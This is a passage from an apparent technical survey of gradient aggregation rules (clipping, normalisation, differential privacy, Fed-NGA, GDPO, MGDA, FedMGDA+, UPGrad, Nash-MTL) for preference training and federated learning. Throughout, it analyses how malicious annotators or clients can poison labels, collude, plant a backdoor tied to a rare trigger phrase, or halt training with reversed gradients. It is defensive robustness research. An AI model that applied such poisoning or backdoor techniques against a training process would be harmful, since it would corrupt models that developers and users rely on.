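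Clipping and normalisation also change where training stops. At $\theta = 0.5$, the two contributors with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$ have gradients $-1$ and $3$. Clipping at $C = 1$ shortens the 3 to 1, so the gradients cancel and training stops there. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes more generally that clipping each participant's gradient can distort the average direction and prevent convergence. Normalisation has a larger effect in this example, because it makes the two gradients cancel at every point between $-1$ and $1$.

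With more contributors, discarding magnitude can be useful. In the earlier example, ten people set a target answer length. Nine want 100 words, and the tenth wants 120 but asks for 300. If each person's loss is the squared distance from their request, normalised gradients settle at 100 words, because above that point nine people pull the target down and one pulls it up, each with equal force. The exaggeration therefore has no effect, but neither would an honest request for 120, which would have moved the target to 102 under averaging.

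Clipping, which limits the length of each gradient, can also help when random sampling gives attackers a majority. Federated systems usually draw only some participants for each round. If 5 of 20 are malicious and a round draws 3 at random, the attackers outnumber the honest participants in 14% of rounds, and any rule that relies on an honest majority fails in those rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested clipping with 5 malicious clients out of 20 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The robust rules in the test withstood an attack that shifts the model back towards its starting point only when they were combined with clipping.

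### The link to user-level privacy

Differential privacy uses the same limit to hide whether a person took part in training. At the user level, it requires that for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $E$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta.$$

Here $M$ is the randomised training procedure, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. The usual method clips each person's update, sums the clipped updates, and adds enough random noise to mask any one of them.

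Clipping must apply to each person's whole contribution. The standard method in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) clips the gradient of each example. This limits the influence of one example, but someone with 500 examples can still have up to 500 times that influence. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) treats each user as the unit of privacy and samples a fixed number of gradients from each.

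If one person's data can barely change the distribution of trained models, false data can barely change it either. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a guarantee for classifiers. Let $F_A$ be the expected confidence in the top answer, averaged over the randomness in training, and $F_B$ the expected confidence in the runner-up. Ignoring $\delta$, the top answer stays on top against any $q$ malicious users if

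$$q < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}.$$

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 2.08, so the guarantee covers two malicious users. With $\varepsilon = 1$ it covers one, and with $\varepsilon = 3$ it covers none. Xie and colleagues found that moderately strong privacy certified more predictions than very strong privacy, because lowering $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which reduces the model's confidence. They also proved that $q$ malicious users trying to minimise a non-negative loss can't reduce its expected value below about $e^{-q\varepsilon}$ times its value without the attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that limit is 37% of the original value for two users and under 1% for ten.

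These guarantees offer little protection at the privacy levels that preference training has used so far. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, trained private reward models with $\varepsilon = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 8$. At $\varepsilon = 3$, Xie and colleagues' guarantee covers even one malicious user only if the top answer has over 400 times the runner-up's confidence. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the ratio must be nearly nine million.

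Stronger privacy made the summaries worse in the summarisation experiment, where 1,800 users supplied 50 labels each. At $\varepsilon = 3$, every private method produced summaries that lost more than half the time to those of the model before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 8$, Zhang and colleagues' method won 63% of comparisons with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, up from 39%. Their method averages each user's gradient and then discards outliers instead of clipping. It always keeps a user whose gradient is close to those of at least two thirds of the sampled users, and always drops one whose gradient is close to those of fewer than half. This needs much less noise than user-level clipping (0.189 against 0.750 with 50 labels per user and $\varepsilon = 8$).

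The outlier step might also catch crude attackers, although the experiments didn't include any. It would catch sincere minorities too. Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that all users share one underlying reward, so it doesn't account for users who are far from the others because they want something different.

### From labels to votes

Normalisation with equal weights gives every account the same influence, however many labels it supplies. If one contributor supplies 5 labels and another 500, pooling the labels gives them about 1% and 99% of the weight, while normalisation gives them half each. The direction from the contributor with 5 labels is also less reliable, because if labelling errors are independent, the noise in an average of 5 labels has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in an average of 500.

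Whether normalisation helps against an attacker depends on the attacker's supply of labels and accounts. Suppose 100 honest contributors supply 50 labels each, and one attacker has 500 labels to distribute among accounts.

| Attacker's accounts | Labels per account | Attacker's share, weighted by labels | Attacker's share, accounts equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
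| 100 | 5 | 9.1% | 50% |

Giving each account an equal vote takes most of the weight away from an attacker limited to one account, but an attacker who can open accounts freely gains far more weight that way than they could by labelling. Equal votes therefore suit a company that employs identified annotators better than one that learns from anonymous users. Requiring, for example, 50 labels before an account gets a vote would limit an attacker who can produce about 500 labels to ten accounts, but it would also exclude honest people who label only occasionally.

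Normalisation may add little where annotators label similar numbers of pairs. In the 70-annotator safety dataset that Wu and colleagues studied, four colluders would have the same weight with or without normalisation if the work was evenly divided. Normalisation could even help an attacker who labels few pairs but falsifies all of them to serve one target, since those few labels would get the same total weight as another annotator's many.

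### What a vote of fixed length can still do

Normalisation controls only the length of each contributor's gradient. If honest gradients point in many different directions, they largely cancel, and a small coordinated group can match them. For example, if 90 honest contributors submit unit vectors at right angles to each other, the sum has length $\sqrt{90}$, or about 9.5. If 10 colluders all submit the same unit vector, their sum has length 10. The colluders are only a tenth of the 100 contributors, but they contribute slightly more to the average than the other 90 combined.

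An attacker can also repeat the same small push at every step. With 100 contributors and a step size of 0.01, one contributor moves the parameters by 0.0001 per step, which adds up to 1 after 10,000 steps if nobody opposes it. Somebody probably will oppose it on an ordinary prompt, but the honest contributors may have no relevant pairs for a prompt containing a rare trigger phrase.

Under DPO, normalisation strengthens this attack by removing a natural brake, the factor $1-\sigma(z)$, which shrinks as the model learns a label. For a contributor with a single pair, normalising gives

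$$\frac{-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v}{\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,\|v\|} = -\frac{v}{\|v\|},$$

so the factor disappears. In a log-linear policy, where $v$ is constant, a contributor with one false label pushes as hard at the ten-thousandth step as at the first.

Honest contributors cause a related problem. Suppose the model already satisfies someone almost completely, so that their true gradient has length 0.01, while the random choice of pairs for this step adds noise of length 0.1. Dividing the noisy gradient by its length produces a full vote that is nearly all noise. Smoothed normalisation, which *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* describes, reduces this effect by using $g_k/(\alpha + \|g_k\|)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a gradient of length 1 shrinks to 0.91, but one of length 0.01 grows only to 0.09. No output is longer than 1, so the $2/m$ bound for a single aggregation still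 holds. However, an attacker who submits a long gradient again outweighs honest contributors with short ones.

Research on Byzantine attacks confirms that limiting the size of each submission isn't enough. An attacker can keep each submission within the normal variation of honest gradients and bias it the same way in every round. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proposed centred clipping, which limits each submission's distance from a reference point instead of its length. Participants also send a running average of their gradients, which reduces honest variation, so an attacker can add less bias without standing out. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) presented an attack that defeats this defence by using the reference point, which the server broadcasts to everyone. The attacker must be able to submit any vector, so an annotator who can only choose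 between two answers may be unable to carry out this attack.

### Fed-NGA

*Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning Employing Normalized Gradients on Non-IID Datasets* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on normalisation under attack. In its algorithm, Fed-NGA, the server normalises each participant's gradient and takes a weighted average. The weights follow dataset size, so participants with more data have more influence. Participant $k$, with weight $w_k$, can shift the average by at most $2w_k$ by changing its gradient.

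The convergence proof rests on a short calculation. Let $F$ be the weighted average of all the participants' losses, and let $H$ be the honest participants' share of the weight. Suppose every honest gradient makes an angle with the gradient of $F$ whose cosine is at least $c$. Each honest unit vector then contributes at least $c$ in the useful direction, and each malicious one contributes $-1$ at worst. The total is at least

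$$Hc - (1-H),$$

which is positive as long as the attackers' share is below $c/(1+c)$. If all honest gradients agree perfectly, $c = 1$ and the method tolerates any share under one half. If they can be 60 degrees away from the overall gradient, the limit is one third. At 80 degrees it is about 15%, and at 90 degrees it is zero. Zuo and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the distance $\vartheta$ between unit vectors, as $(2-\vartheta^2/2)H > 1$.

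If this condition holds, the gradients change smoothly, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, then the length of $F$'s gradient, averaged over the run, falls to zero. The losses needn't be convex. After $T$ steps, the bound on this average is of order $1/T^{1/2-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number that the developer chooses. The bound grows as the share of attackers approaches the limit. With $c = 0.5$, it is ten times as large with 30% attackers as with none.

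Zuo and colleagues describe the result as covering heterogeneous data, but their assumption rules out lasting disagreement. It requires the cosine to be at least $c$ for every participant and at every setting of the parameters. Since $\nabla F$ is the weighted sum of the individual gradients, measuring each of them along its direction gives

$$\|\nabla F\| \;\ge\; c \sum_{k} w_k\,\|g_k\|.$$

When the left side is zero, every $g_k$ must be zero too, so everyone's loss levels off at the same point. The contributors with losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta+1)^2$ violate this assumption everywhere between $-1$ and $1$, where their gradients point in opposite directions. People with different values would probably violate it too. The loss $F$ also includes the data that malicious participants hold. This makes sense for a hacked phone that holds genuine data, but a lying annotator's data are the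 false labels themselves.

For strongly convex losses, Zuo and colleagues prove faster convergence under a stricter condition. With identical data, their formula requires honest contributors to hold at least $L/(L+\mu)$ of the weight, where $L$ and $\mu$ are the largest and smallest curvature. Attackers can therefore hold at most $\mu/(L+\mu)$, or 9% if $L$ is ten times $\mu$. The paper mistakenly gives $L/(L+\mu)$ as the tolerated share of attackers.

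The experiments used MNIST, with the images divided unevenly among 100 participants. For the most uneven division, the figures below are the best test accuracy a small convolutional network reached during 10,000 steps. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Attack and attackers' share | Fed-NGA | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 97.6 |
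| Reversed and enlarged gradient, 40% | 96.8 | 9.8 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Random vector, 40% | 96.8 | 29.2 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Vector of ones, 20% | 89.6 | 11.4 | 93.4 | 88.7 |
| Vector of ones, 40% | 80.4 | 10.3 | 50.9 | 19.3 |

Normalisation reduced performance by about one percentage point when nobody attacked, and it nearly neutralised the first two attacks. It was less effective when every attacker sent the same vector of ones in every round, as one would expect, because that attack depends more on a consistent direction than on size. Fed-NGA still performed much better than either median when 40% of contributors were attackers. It took only 40% longer than plain averaging, while the geometric median took 45 times as long as Fed-NGA.

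None of the three attacks targets normalisation specifically. Reporting the best accuracy during a run hides any later collapse, and test accuracy would also not reveal the narrow attacks that matter most for preference data, such as promoting one response.

### Normalising rewards by criterion

Recent work on training language models usually normalises criteria rather than contributors. Much of it modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to one prompt and scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

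With several criteria, developers have usually added up the rewards and normalised the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this can erase the difference between meeting one criterion and meeting two. Suppose two responses are each scored 0 or 1 on two criteria. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are $-0.71$ and $0.71$. If their totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same. GDPO normalises each criterion separately and then adds the results, so the advantages in the second case become $-1.41$ and $1.41$. It then rescales the advantages across the batch to keep their overall size stable. On AIME, a mathematics competition, GDPO raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one 1.5-billion-parameter model compared with GRPO.

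*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, and *LightningRL* (2026), on models that generate text in parallel blocks, adopted the same approach to keep trade-offs between criteria visible. The approach also stops a criterion from dominating just because its scores have a wider range. In one GDPO experiment, correctness scores ranged from $-3$ to $3$ and formatting scores from 0 to 1.

The GDPO experiments showed that a model may concentrate on the easiest criterion even when all the criteria have equal scales and another has a larger weight. *SAW* (2026) and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) therefore adjust the criteria's weights during training. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise, as it does for a nearly satisfied contributor. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that with a reward model trained on preferences,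 leaving out this division improved the quality and variety of responses.

None of this limits a single annotator's influence, because their labels have already shaped the reward model. Suppose four responses have helpfulness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and poisoned labels raise the first score to 10. Its advantage goes from $-1.16$ to $1.46$, so training now promotes the response it would have suppressed. With four responses, no advantage can exceed 1.5, but this only limits the effect of each response's score and doesn't limit the influence of an annotator who corrupts the scores.

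If each contributor is an automated judge, meaning a model that scores every response, the developer can treat each judge as a separate criterion and normalise its scores. With $m$ equally weighted judges and four responses per prompt, one corrupt judge can then change a response's combined advantage by at most $3/m$ before the final rescaling. Applying this method to human annotators would require a separate reward model for each of them, and they rarely supply enough labels to train one.

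## Minimum-norm common-descent directions

Normalisation limits how far one contributor can move the average, but an averaged update can still raise some contributors' losses while lowering others'. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) prevents this by choosing new weights at every step so that a small enough update either lowers every included contributor's loss or leaves the model unchanged. An attacker therefore can't raise an included honest contributor's loss. But MGDA protects the attacker's submission in the same way, so one dishonest contributor can stop training.

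### From the worst improvement to the shortest vector

Suppose the developer updates the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta d$. If $\eta$ is small, contributor $k$'s loss falls by about $\eta\langle g_k, d\rangle$, where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. MGDA chooses the $d$ that makes the smallest of these improvements as large as possible:

$$\max_d \Big(\min_k \langle g_k, d\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2\Big).$$

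The second term keeps $d$ from growing without limit, since doubling $d$ would otherwise double every improvement.

The smallest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average. We can therefore replace the minimum over contributors with a minimum over weights $\lambda_k$ that are non-negative and sum to one:

$$\max_d \min_\lambda \Big(\Big\langle \sum_k \lambda_k g_k,\, d\Big\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\|d\|^2\Big).$$

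This expression is linear in $\lambda$ and concave in $d$, and the set of possible weights is closed and bounded, so we can swap the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed weights, the best $d$ is then the weighted average itself, and the value there is half its squared length. That leaves the dual problem:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\|\sum_k \lambda_k g_k\Big\|^2, \qquad d = \sum_k \lambda^*_k g_k.$$

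The weighted averages of the gradients make up their convex hull, so $d$ is the shortest vector in the hull. If the hull contains zero, then $d = 0$ and the model is at a Pareto stationary point.

In the FedMGDA+ paper, Hu and colleagues derive the same rule from agnostic federated learning, which minimises the largest individual loss. They subtract each user's current loss, so that the problem becomes minimising the worst change in loss, and then approximate that change for a small step.

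With two gradients, the dual has only one unknown, the weight $\lambda$ on $g_1$. Setting the derivative of $\|\lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda)g_2\|^2$ to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{\langle g_2 - g_1,\, g_2\rangle}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2},$$

which we round to 0 if it is negative and to 1 if it is above 1. If the two gradients have the same length, $\lambda$ is one half. MGDA therefore gives the same update as the plain average for two normalised gradients.

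For more than two gradients, a standard solver can find the weights from the gradients' inner products alone. This helps with large models, where storing a separate gradient for every contributor takes a lot of memory. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) describes a way to compute the inner products without storing all the gradients, which cut memory use by 87–93% in its image-classification experiments.

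### Why every included loss falls

MGDA's central property is that, for every contributor $k$,

$$\langle g_k, d\rangle \ge \|d\|^2.$$

To prove it, start at $d$ and move a fraction $t$ of the way towards $g_k$. The new point is still in the hull, so it can't be shorter than $d$:

$$\|d + t(g_k - d)\|^2 \ge \|d\|^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2\langle d,\, g_k - d\rangle + t\,\|g_k - d\|^2 \ge 0.$$

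Letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\langle d, g_k - d\rangle \ge 0$, which is the claim.

The property turns into a guarantee about losses if the gradients change smoothly. Let $\kappa$ be an upper limit on each loss's curvature. Then

$$L_k(\theta - \eta d) \;\le\; L_k(\theta) - \eta\langle g_k, d\rangle + \frac{\kappa\eta^2}{2}\|d\|^2 \;\le\; L_k(\theta) - \eta\Big(1 - \frac{\kappa\eta}{2}\Big)\|d\|^2.$$

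Any step size below $2/\kappa$ therefore lowers every included loss, unless $d$ is zero. The argument requires only that contributor $k$'s gradient be exact, so it holds even if all the others are Byzantine. In the earlier example, nine contributors reported a gradient of 1 and the tenth reported $-100$, making the average $-9.1$. The hull of these gradients runs from $-100$ to 1 and contains zero, so MGDA leaves the model unchanged.

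MGDA guarantees a lower loss only for contributors whose gradients are included in the update, and only on their own preference pairs. Suppose an honest contributor's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and an attacker's is $(0, 1)$, where the second parameter affects only prompts that contain a rare trigger phrase. MGDA returns $(0.5, 0.5)$. The honest contributor's loss falls, but half of the update goes towards the backdoor because no honest contributor has a preference pair that would oppose it.

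### How much influence one contributor has

We can work out exactly which updates an attacker can produce. Let $h$ be the direction MGDA would choose from the honest gradients alone. Since $h$ is a weighted average of those gradients, the central property also applies to it, so $\langle h, d\rangle \ge \|d\|^2$ whatever the attacker submits. We can rewrite this as

$$\Big\|d - \frac{h}{2}\Big\| \le \frac{\|h\|}{2}.$$

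Every possible $d$ therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from zero to $h$. Any two points in this ball are at most $\|h\|$ apart, so an attacker can change the update by at most $\|h\|$. A single contributor can cause the full change, because submitting $-h$ gives $d = 0$ and submitting $h$ gives $d = h$.

One contributor can change MGDA's update much more than it can change a normalised average. With 100 contributors, one of them can move the normalised average by at most 0.02. If the honest gradients have length one and all agree, the same contributor can move MGDA's update by 1, reducing it to zero.

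MGDA does have an advantage against an attacker with many accounts. Copies of a gradient don't change the convex hull, so ten accounts that submit the same gradient have no more effect than one. For the same reason, honest contributors gain no weight by outnumbering an attacker. If nine contributors submit $(1, 0)$ and one submits $(0, 1)$, the average is $(0.9, 0.1)$, but MGDA returns $(0.5, 0.5)$.

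### One contributor can stop training

An attacker who knows an honest gradient $g_1$ can submit $-c\,g_1$ for any positive $c$. Weights of $c/(1+c)$ on $g_1$ and $1/(1+c)$ on the attacker's gradient then make the weighted average zero. Normalising the gradients doesn't help, because the resulting unit vectors still point in opposite directions.

An annotator can carry out this attack on DPO just by labeling pairs. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, so an annotator who labels the same pairs as another contributor, with every label reversed, submits exactly the opposite gradient. If the developer computes each contributor's gradient on all of their pairs, MGDA returns zero at the first step. The parameters don't change, so it returns zero at every later step too. Two sincere annotators with opposite tastes would have the same effect. Having several people label each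 pair helps a majority overrule a false label, but it also creates the overlap that this attack needs.

Gradients that are nearly opposite also make the update small. If two unit gradients are at an angle $\varphi$, their midpoint has length $\cos(\varphi/2)$, and including other gradients cannot make $d$ longer. At 170 degrees, the update has length at most 0.087, and the guaranteed improvement, which depends on the squared length, is at most 0.8% of what full agreement would give.

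Sampling a random subset of contributors each round limits the damage, because an attacker can block only the rounds that include them. If each round draws 10 of 100 contributors, a lone attacker appears in 10% of rounds, but if there are ten attackers, at least one appears in 67%. Sampling also weakens the common-descent guarantee, because an update can raise the loss of contributors who were not sampled.

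Hu and colleagues recommend sampling for another reason, arguing that MGDA stops after one step when users outnumber the model's parameters. This is not always true. If ten users of a one-parameter model all have a gradient of 1, zero isn't in the hull of their gradients, so MGDA can still take a step. Language models also have far more parameters than contributors, so opposing gradients are the more serious problem.

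### Small gradients get most of the weight

Every gradient is in the hull, so $d$ can't be longer than the shortest one. Suppose two contributors submit $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. The formula for two gradients gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.01}{1.01} \approx 0.0099, \qquad d \approx (0.0099,\; 0.099).$$

The contributor with the small gradient gets 99% of the weight. Both losses improve at the same rate, but $d$ is only about a fifth as long as the plain average, $(0.5, 0.05)$.

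With plain gradient descent, this slows training. If the optimiser rescales each update to a fixed length, the small gradient also determines the update's direction. The direction becomes roughly $(0.1, 0.995)$, which gives the second contributor 99.5% of the best improvement available for a step of that length and the first only 10%. In the ball described above, an attacker can turn the update almost 90 degrees away from $h$ only by making it very short, but rescaling restores it to the fixed length. Rescaling can also make the step too long for the guarantee, which assumes that the step shrinks along with $d$.

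Adam can break the guarantee more directly, because it rescales each coordinate separately. The gradients $(6, -8)$ and $(2, 4)$ give $d = (3, 1)$, which lowers both losses. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the same amount, so it follows $(1, 1)$. The inner product of $(1, 1)$ with the first gradient is $-2$, so this step raises the first contributor's loss.

Preference training produces small gradients even without an attacker's effort, because DPO down-weights a pair as the model learns its label. For a log-linear policy, a contributor with one false label that the model has already learned could therefore be in almost the same position as the second contributor above. Normalising the gradients first would change the result to $(0.5, 0.5)$, but training would then keep reinforcing the learned label.

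This weakness has also shown up in experiments without attackers. Quinton and Rey treated every training image as a separate objective and trained small classifiers on datasets of 1,024 images each. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, MGDA reached 32.9% accuracy and plain averaging reached 47.7%. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, MGDA reached 41.7% and plain averaging 69.6%. They attribute MGDA's lower accuracy to its sensitivity to small gradients.

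Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, observed a similar imbalance in a model trained on three indoor-scene tasks. MGDA estimated surface orientation more accurately than training on a plain sum of the losses, with an average error of 24.9 degrees against 28.2. It was much worse at dividing the image into objects, with an overlap score of 30.5% against 39.3%. They attribute the imbalance to MGDA's bias towards the task with the smallest gradient.

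### Pareto stationarity with an attacker's objective

The usual convergence theorems for these methods prove that training approaches a Pareto stationary point. In their 2026 framework for gradient aggregation, Hu and colleagues prove this for any rule whose direction lies in the convex hull and has a non-negative inner product with every gradient. Let $F_0$ be the sum of all the losses at the start and $K$ the limit on that sum's curvature. With non-negative losses and a suitable step size, the shortest vector in the hull has length at most

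$$\sqrt{\frac{2KF_0}{T}}$$

at some point in the first $T$ steps. The losses needn't be convex.

An attacker can stop training without violating this theorem. If the attacker's gradient puts zero in the convex hull of the gradients, the shortest vector in the hull has length zero, and the untrained model already satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

Adding an objective can create new Pareto stationary points but can't remove any, because a weighted average of gradients that equals zero still equals zero when the new objective gets zero weight. Suppose two honest contributors have losses $(\theta-1)^2$ and $(\theta-2)^2$, and training starts at $\theta = 0$. With only these losses, the stationary points are the values from 1 to 2, and MGDA moves $\theta$ up to 1. An attacker with the loss $(\theta+100)^2$ extends the stationary range to everything from $-100$ to 2. The starting point is now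 stationary, so MGDA leaves $\theta$ at 0, even though increasing it would reduce both honest losses.

Convexity doesn't solve the problem, since all three losses in this example are convex and every point from $-100$ to 2 is still both Pareto optimal and stationary. A useful robustness theorem would have to define convergence using only the honest contributors' losses.

### FedMGDA+

Hu and colleagues released FedMGDA+, which adapts MGDA to federated learning, in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. Each round has five steps:

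1. The server chooses some of the users and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these users trains the model on their own data and returns the starting parameters minus the final ones.
3. The server divides each user's submission by its length.
4. The server finds the weights that make the weighted average as short as possible, while keeping each weight within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of a preset value.
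5. The server moves the model a step in the opposite direction to that average.

If users take one step on all their data, their submissions are proportional to their gradients. After several local steps, or with small batches, the submissions only approximate the gradients, so the common-descent property also holds only approximately.

FedMGDA+ is designed to defend against users who inflate their losses. Agnostic federated learning is especially vulnerable to this attack. Suppose an attacker has a loss of 0.3 and an honest user has a loss of 0.5. If the attacker adds 1 to its reported loss, that loss becomes the largest, at 1.3, and agnostic federated learning trains only on the attacker's loss. Training can't bring the reported loss below 1, so the attacker keeps control as long as the honest user's loss stays below 1.

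Another method, q-FedAvg, is a compromise between agnostic learning and the standard method, FedAvg, which averages users' updates with fixed weights. In effect, q-FedAvg multiplies each user's gradient by that user's loss raised to the power $q$. In the same example, adding 1 to the attacker's loss increases their share of the weight from 26% to 87% if $q = 2$, but only from 49% to 52% if $q = 0.1$.

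Adding a constant to a loss has no effect on FedMGDA+, because the server uses only gradients and $L_k + c$ has the same gradient as $L_k$. Multiplying a loss by a positive number scales its gradient by the same factor, which normalisation removes. Plain MGDA would give a longer gradient less weight, so an attacker would gain more by shrinking their loss than by inflating it, but normalisation blocks both. It can't remove a negative factor, which reverses the gradient and lets the attacker halt training.

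### The single-attacker tests

Hu and colleagues tested the added constant on Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the data between two users. The attacker had the records of the 413 people with a PhD, and the other user had the remaining 32,148. Both users took part in all 500 rounds of training a logistic regression model. The accuracies below come from the 2020 version of the paper and are averages over five runs.

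| Method | Constant added | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, PhD group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic federated learning | 0 | 83.26 | 77.90 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 1 | 81.86 | 74.25 |
| q-FedAvg, $q=5$ | 0 | 83.26 | 76.80 |
| q-FedAvg, $q=5$ | 10,000 | 81.07 | 73.48 |
| q-FedAvg, $q=2$ | 0 | 83.30 | 76.46 |
| q-FedAvg, $q=2$ | 10,000 | 82.50 | 75.69 |
| q-FedAvg, $q=0.1$ | 0 | 83.44 | 76.46 |
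| q-FedAvg, $q=0.1$ | 10,000 | 83.36 | 76.80 |
| FedMGDA+ | Any | 83.24 | 76.58 |
| Training on the PhD group only | – | 81.05 | 72.82 |

The constants for the two attacked methods aren't comparable, because agnostic learning uses each user's average loss and q-FedAvg uses their total loss. With a large enough constant, agnostic learning and q-FedAvg with $q = 5$ came close to the result of training on the PhD group alone. The attack reduced accuracy even for the PhD group, since 413 people are too few to train a good model.

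This is a mild test, because even complete control by the attacker lowers overall accuracy by only about two percentage points. The FedMGDA+ result also follows from algebra, since the constant never reaches the server's calculation. FedAvg isn't in the comparison, but its fixed weights would make it immune to an added constant for the same reason.

The second test used CIFAR-10, and the attacker multiplied their loss by a constant. Hu and colleagues gave each of 100 users 400 training images from at most five of the ten classes. The attacker took part in all 1,500 rounds, but 20% of users participated each time, which diluted the attack. Hu and colleagues published a chart of the results but no table of accuracies. Every method that didn't normalise gradients, including FedAvg, was less accurate under attack, and q-FedAvg lost the most accuracy. FedMGDA+ ended up slightly more accurate than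 without the attack.

The comparison included a version of FedAvg with normalised gradients, and only the methods without normalisation were harmed. The protection against scaling therefore seems to come from normalisation rather than MGDA's choice of weights. Normalisation also makes the step size harder to choose, because the submissions don't get shorter as training converges. In one CIFAR-10 setting without an attacker, FedMGDA+ reached an average accuracy of only 6.5% with a constant step size of 1, but 68–70% when the step size decreased during training.

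An annotator who supplies only labels cannot carry out either attack, because the developer computes the loss. The closest equivalent would be to submit many more pairs than other annotators, but averaging each annotator's pairs already removes that advantage.

Hu and colleagues' results show that FedMGDA+ resists two ways of exaggerating a loss. They didn't test a reversed gradient, which is the attack that MGDA's veto makes most dangerous, or colluding users, false labels, backdoors, or an attacker who shrinks their loss. The results therefore don't show that FedMGDA+ resists Byzantine contributors in general.

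### The vetoes in UPGrad and Nash-MTL

Quinton and Rey introduced UPGrad, which also avoids raising any included loss. It replaces each gradient with the closest direction that has a non-negative inner product with every gradient, then averages the results. If no gradients conflict, UPGrad is the plain average.

Nash-MTL, from Navon and colleagues, treats the update as a negotiation in which each objective's gain is $\langle g_k, d\rangle$. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains over all directions up to a fixed length. The logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, so everyone must gain something, and the fallback if they can't is no update. Apart from its length, the solution is $d = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$, with positive weights that satisfy

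$$\langle g_k, d\rangle = \frac{1}{\alpha_k}.$$

Four small examples show how the rules differ. For Nash-MTL, only the direction matters.

| Gradients | MGDA | UPGrad | Nash-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,\,0.1)$ | $(0.0099,\,0.099)$ | $(0.5,\,0.05)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ | $0$ | $0$ | No solution |
| $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ | $0$ | $(0,\,0.33)$ | No solution |
| $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$ | $0$ | $0$ | No solution |

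Each gradient contributes to UPGrad's update in proportion to its length, which prevents a small gradient from dominating but favours large ones. For $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 100)$, UPGrad returns $(0.5, 50)$, so a developer who expects attacks would still need to normalise the gradients. Nash-MTL is unaffected by gradient length, and for two objectives it is equivalent to adding their normalised gradients.

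The third example shows that UPGrad's veto can be narrower than MGDA's. An attacker who opposes the first contributor blocks that contributor's progress, but training continues for the second. Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a federated test in which the attacker opposed one randomly chosen client at a time. Accuracy was 21% with MGDA, 43% with Nash-MTL, 51% with UPGrad and 54% for training without an attacker.

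Nash-MTL has no solution when two gradients are exactly opposed. Navon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the gradients are linearly independent unless the model is already at a Pareto stationary point. Nearly opposed gradients can cause a different problem if the implementation gives every update the same length, as the official one does. If an attacker's gradient is 170 degrees from that of a single honest contributor, the update points 85 degrees away from the honest gradient but keeps its full length. Hu and colleagues found that the constant length also made Nash-MTL unstable near stationary points, and that rescaling the weights to sum to one solved this.

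The last example works against any rule that never raises a submitted loss, and in any number of dimensions. Let the attacker submit $-\sum_k w_k g_k$, the negative of a weighted average of the honest gradients with every weight positive. The rule must choose a $d$ with

$$\langle g_k, d\rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every honest } k, \qquad -\sum_k w_k\langle g_k, d\rangle \ge 0.$$

A sum of non-negative terms can be zero or less only if every term is zero, so $\langle g_k, d\rangle = 0$ for every honest contributor. To first order, no honest contributor makes progress. To keep training under this attack, the developer needs a rule that can raise at least one submitted loss.

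## Capping the weight of each contributor

MGDA puts no limit on the weight of any one gradient, so it can give an attacker enough weight to cancel everyone else's progress. If each gradient's share of the total weight is capped, training can continue even when it raises the attacker's loss. The cap applies to honest contributors too, so an honest minority also loses its power to block updates that harm it.

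### From the plain average to MGDA

A capped rule looks for the shortest weighted average, as MGDA does, but allows a smaller set of weights. In FedMGDA+, Hu and colleagues start from preset weights $\lambda^0_k$ and keep each final weight within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its preset value:

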